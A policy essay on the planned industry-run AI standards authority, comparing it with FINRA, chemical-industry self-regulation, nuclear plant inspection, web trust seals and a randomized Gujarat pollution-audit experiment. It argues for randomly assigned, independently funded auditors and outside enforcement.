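FINRA, the model for the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is funded by fees from the stockbrokers it oversees. If a broker persuades a retired customer to put her savings into shares that are far too risky for her, FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's records, and a hearing panel can fine him, suspend him or bar him from the industry. A barred broker can't simply move to a firm outside FINRA, because membership is compulsory. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a court. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules.

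The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones. Some critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors develop conflicts of interest and the board slowly loses sight of the public's priorities. Government supervision doesn't guarantee effective oversight either, since FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm and missed his fraud.

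Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, propose a body more like the boards that write accounting rules. It would keep updating auditors' methods instead of issuing one fixed standard. They point out that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to read images and then to create them. An audit standard for the original product would not have covered much of what the later one could do.

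This board would establish facts and leave any punishment to others. An accountant who finds that a company owes more than it owns reports it, and creditors and courts decide what happens next. Similarly, an AI auditor would report that a model can help with a cyberattack, and regulators would decide whether the company may sell it. This keeps fact-finding separate from politics, but it depends on regulators being willing to act on the findings.

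A government regulator can do all four jobs itself and can compel a company to cooperate. Its main difficulty is usually getting reliable information. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board in India regulates about 20,000 factories and can cut off their water and electricity, but for years the audits it received were so unreliable that it barely read them.

### An industry programme without penalties

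The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied example of an industry policing itself. The industry's trade association set it up in 1989, after the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies had fallen from 30 per cent to about 15 per cent in a decade. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but let each company decide how much to cut.

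Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by their chief executive, to the association. One of its board members described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so during the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked without penalties. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

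Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership can work like insurance, since a company with a poor record can cite its membership after an accident as proof that it took care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that removed fixed differences between companies. That analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can't show that the programme did harm. Neither analysis found that members improved faster.

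The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990 and members did not, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation, since Barnett and King found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the programme began. If members were no cleaner than before, some of that protection was undeserved. Cunningham (1994) argued in *Policing Pollution* that the programme suffered from collective action problems, in which each company benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it helps to earn it.

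Requiring outside certification did not clearly reduce members' emissions or accidents. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox blamed the low cost of joining and the lack of enforcement. The industry said it was reforming the programme, and from 2005 members had to get third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others, 821 in all, before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

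There are two likely explanations. The certificates covered management systems rather than emissions, so a plant could keep excellent records and still pollute heavily. Companies also chose and paid their own certifiers. Neither study can separate these explanations. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a modest improvement could go unnoticed.

Some evidence favours voluntary programmes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that joining Responsible Care made accidents less likely. An explosion harms a company's own plant and workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary programme may therefore work better where companies already have a strong reason to improve and mainly need advice. If so, voluntary programmes would suit sharing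 methods to prevent model theft, which every AI developer wants to stop, but would probably do less about harms to outsiders.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams of engineers, including staff from other companies, to inspect each nuclear plant and grade it. INPO has traditionally announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad one is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

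The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can shut down a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. In 1988, INPO also told the board of Philadelphia Electric that the company's managers had failed at Peach Bottom, a plant where operators had slept on duty, and the company's top executives soon left.

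American reactors became much more reliable during the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO wasn't the only cause, since the commission was also tightening its rules. But INPO's inspections had three advantages over Responsible Care's self-assessments. Engineers from outside the company inspected the plants, they looked at how a plant ran as well as its paperwork, and a company that ignored them risked a visit from the commission, which could close its plant.

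Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has a small number of companies that can all suffer from one company's accident, but the AI companies compete with each other. In the 1980s, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so a manager from Ohio could inspect a reactor in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would help him take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's unreleased models would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. AI inspectors would therefore have to come from outside the competing companies, which makes skilled ones harder to find.

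INPO also keeps its grades confidential. That probably makes plant staff more open with inspectors, but it leaves the public dependent on the regulator. If an AI authority kept its grades secret and there were no regulator, outsiders would have very little reason to trust it or the companies it inspects.

### A seal that careless websites wanted

In the early 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe to review their privacy practices, then display its seal. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for spam and harmful software by downloading their programs and signing up for their emails. His study, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that about 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5 per cent rate among the others.

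A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious one gains a lot. If the certifier is lenient, the dubious shops will be the first to apply. Part of the gap may be because TRUSTe assessed privacy, while SiteAdvisor tested for several other kinds of bad behaviour. But few visitors would have known that a seal from a company called TRUSTe did not cover spyware.

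The Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit, ran a seal that competed with TRUSTe's and had stricter admission, and Edelman found no such problem among the sites that carried it. TRUSTe depended on fees from the sites it certified. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with TRUSTe over allegations that it had skipped promised yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

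The Gujarat experiment tested what happens when the company under inspection no longer picks or pays the inspector. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in this Indian state have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

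Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other half carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often less than the measurements cost.
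3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The engineers also checked factories under the old system. They found that 59 per cent were over the legal limit for dust and soot, while the old-style auditors had reported 7 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

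Under the old system, about 56 of every 100 readings across all pollutants were truly within the limits, but the auditors reported that about 84 were. The new system cut these false passes by 80 per cent, from about 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly in the factories under the new rules, where someone different had hired them.

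Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones improved the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or power of about one factory in ten. Better information reduced pollution here because the regulator was able and willing to act on it.

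The experiment changed all four parts at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, for instance, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep getting work even if someone repeats a few of its readings. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, the old Gujarat system had the same conflict of interest as the usual system for financial audits and credit ratings, because the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies funding their own evaluators to the credit-rating agencies, whose similar arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

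### Objections to standards written by AI companies

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel", but says he doesn't oppose rules as such. "The dispute is over who writes them," he wrote in September, according to The Straits Times. Gomez has an interest in this dispute because Cohere competes with these laboratories, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. His worry still isn't unreasonable, because companies have used safety standards against competitors before.

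In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association, a standards body, was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipes objected on fire safety grounds, and plastic pipes do give off fumes when they burn. But the steel makers won by recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, rather than by persuading the experts. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the leading steel company.

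Suppose an AI standards authority run by companies that keep their models private refused to certify any model that its developer could not withdraw after release. Open-weight models would fail automatically, because their developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The rule would have a serious safety argument behind it, but it would also remove the member companies' cheapest competitors from the market. Outsiders could judge which motive mattered more only if the authority published its evidence and let open-weight developers respond to it.

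According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the plan, Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not have to undergo the first round of evaluations. The standards would apply to them if their models became capable enough, and the authority would set that threshold. This spares smaller developers at first, but some people in the industry fear that it will also exclude them while the founders write rules they may later have to follow.

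Fixed costs favour large companies even when everyone acts in good faith. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.02 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $50 billion, and 20 per cent from one with sales of $50 million. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $50 million from the first company and $50,000 from the second, more than enough for both audits. The large company would pay for its competitor's audit, but it also has the most to lose if the competitor causes a scandal.

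Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against customers or other companies, limits what an industry body can do. King and Lenox mention it as one reason why the chemical association did so little to enforce its rules. An AI authority could probably publish a common test without much legal risk. Its members would look more like a cartel to a court if they agreed to delay their models or to refuse business to a developer that failed the test, whatever their reasons. Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance. Congress could also put the authority under an agency's supervision, as it did with stockbrokers' self-regulation. Companies that want strict enforcement may therefore need a government to provide it.

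Manheim and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which a company uses audits to look careful without changing much. They consider the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing body, a laudable attempt to ensure that standards exist, but fear that it could leave companies in control of their content. 李 quotes a person involved in the forum's work who is similarly doubtful and says that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating yet another institution.

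The companies have good answers to some of these objections. They know how their models work and where tests are likely to fail. The Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges that the people best able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector. An industry body can pay salaries that few governments would match. It can also start quickly, as INPO did, while the EU's first harmonised AI standard took years. And without engineers, the people writing a standard might require measurements that nobody can make.

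These are strong reasons for companies to help write the standards and to supply tools and staff, but much weaker reasons to let them decide what counts as a pass. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment, while the money for defining "safe" and "tested" comes entirely from outside the industry. Outside funding would remove one good reason for suspicion, but it will not persuade everybody, because most Americans also have little confidence in the government to regulate AI.

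### The planned authority and the auditors hired for December

Hassabis's original proposal was closer to FINRA than the current plan is. Companies would have submitted models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would have been voluntary at first, but later required to sell a model in the United States. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator with industry input.

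Unless companies are legally required to join and an agency oversees it, the planned authority would be funded like FINRA but lack its power. It would be closer to Responsible Care, although a demanding common test could still make it much more useful. 李 reports that the authority's organisers have not yet agreed whether it should test models itself. Some of them think CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to do everything. Stan notes that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

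The authority also plans to certify auditors, which should help companies avoid incompetent ones. Certification would do little about dishonesty, since the auditors in Gujarat had certificates too. The choice of leaders will matter as well. The list of possible scientific advisers includes Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the organisers have not approached everyone on it. Christiano is well qualified, but an adviser who sits on that board should not help to decide whether an OpenAI model passes.

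The auditors due by 31 December under the White House accord have the same conflict of interest as the old Gujarat auditors, because each company will choose its own. Many will surely be honest, and a firm with other clients has a reputation to protect. But suppose that keeping an AI client happy is worth $2 million to an auditor, and that the auditor would lose its licence if anyone discovered a false report. The auditor would then profit from lying if nobody repeated its tests. If someone repeated one audit in five and always caught the lie, the auditor could expect to lose money by lying whenever its licence was worth more than $10 million.

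### What would make their findings believable

The simplest improvement would be to stop companies from choosing their auditors. The new authority, or preferably CAISI, could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each developer at random and pay it a fixed fee from the levy on companies. Very few firms can test frontier models, and some will have worked for the developer they are assigned, so the list would need rules on conflicts of interest. Companies could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but could not ask for another just because it might be more lenient.

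A second team should then repeat some of the tests without warning. AI is easier to recheck than a factory chimney in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model and let the second team run the same test on it. Judgements are harder to recheck, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's controls on its agents are adequate. Random rechecks would therefore work best for measured results, and auditors would have to publish the reasons for their judgements.

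Auditors also need access that the company can't withdraw when the results look bad. Outside evaluators now usually get access for one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors working inside a company have to keep its secrets, but want the agreements to be public so that readers know what an auditor isn't allowed to tell them.

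They also want auditors to report failures that the company has since fixed. Suppose an auditor finds a way to make a model help with a biological attack, the company blocks that particular request, and the final report includes only the passing result. Readers wouldn't learn that the company's own tests had missed the problem, and other developers couldn't check for it. Details that would help attackers would have to stay secret, but the auditor could still publish what kind of failure it found, how serious it was and whether the company had found it first.

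Someone outside the industry has to be able to act on a bad report. The strongest option is a regulator that can block a release, as the three bills in Congress propose. Until one of them passes, companies could post bonds of the kind Mengesha suggests, which they would lose if they failed to act when a model crossed a threshold they had set in advance. A frontier developer would have far more to lose from a $1 billion bond than from California's top fine. An independent body would have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, because the company could otherwise deny it.

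The people who set the pass mark should not depend on those who have to meet it. A board with a majority of public members, like FINRA's, is a reasonable starting point, and the rotating membership Mengesha proposes for a technical panel would make that panel harder to capture. Small and open-weight developers and people whom the models might harm should also have seats on the board. A larger board would be slower, and delegates with opposing interests contributed to the failure of the OSI network standard. The board could leave test methods to a small technical group and vote only on the pass mark, where the interests of companies and the public differ most.

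Some test results will be too dangerous to publish. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA has never produced a finding that was a national security secret, but a body testing frontier models soon would. Foreign spies would also want to infiltrate it. Government specialists with security clearance could check the secret part of each audit and publish only whether they agreed with the auditor. Foreign governments might not trust an American agency's conclusion, so a second opinion from another country's institute, such as the UK's, would make the result more convincing abroad.
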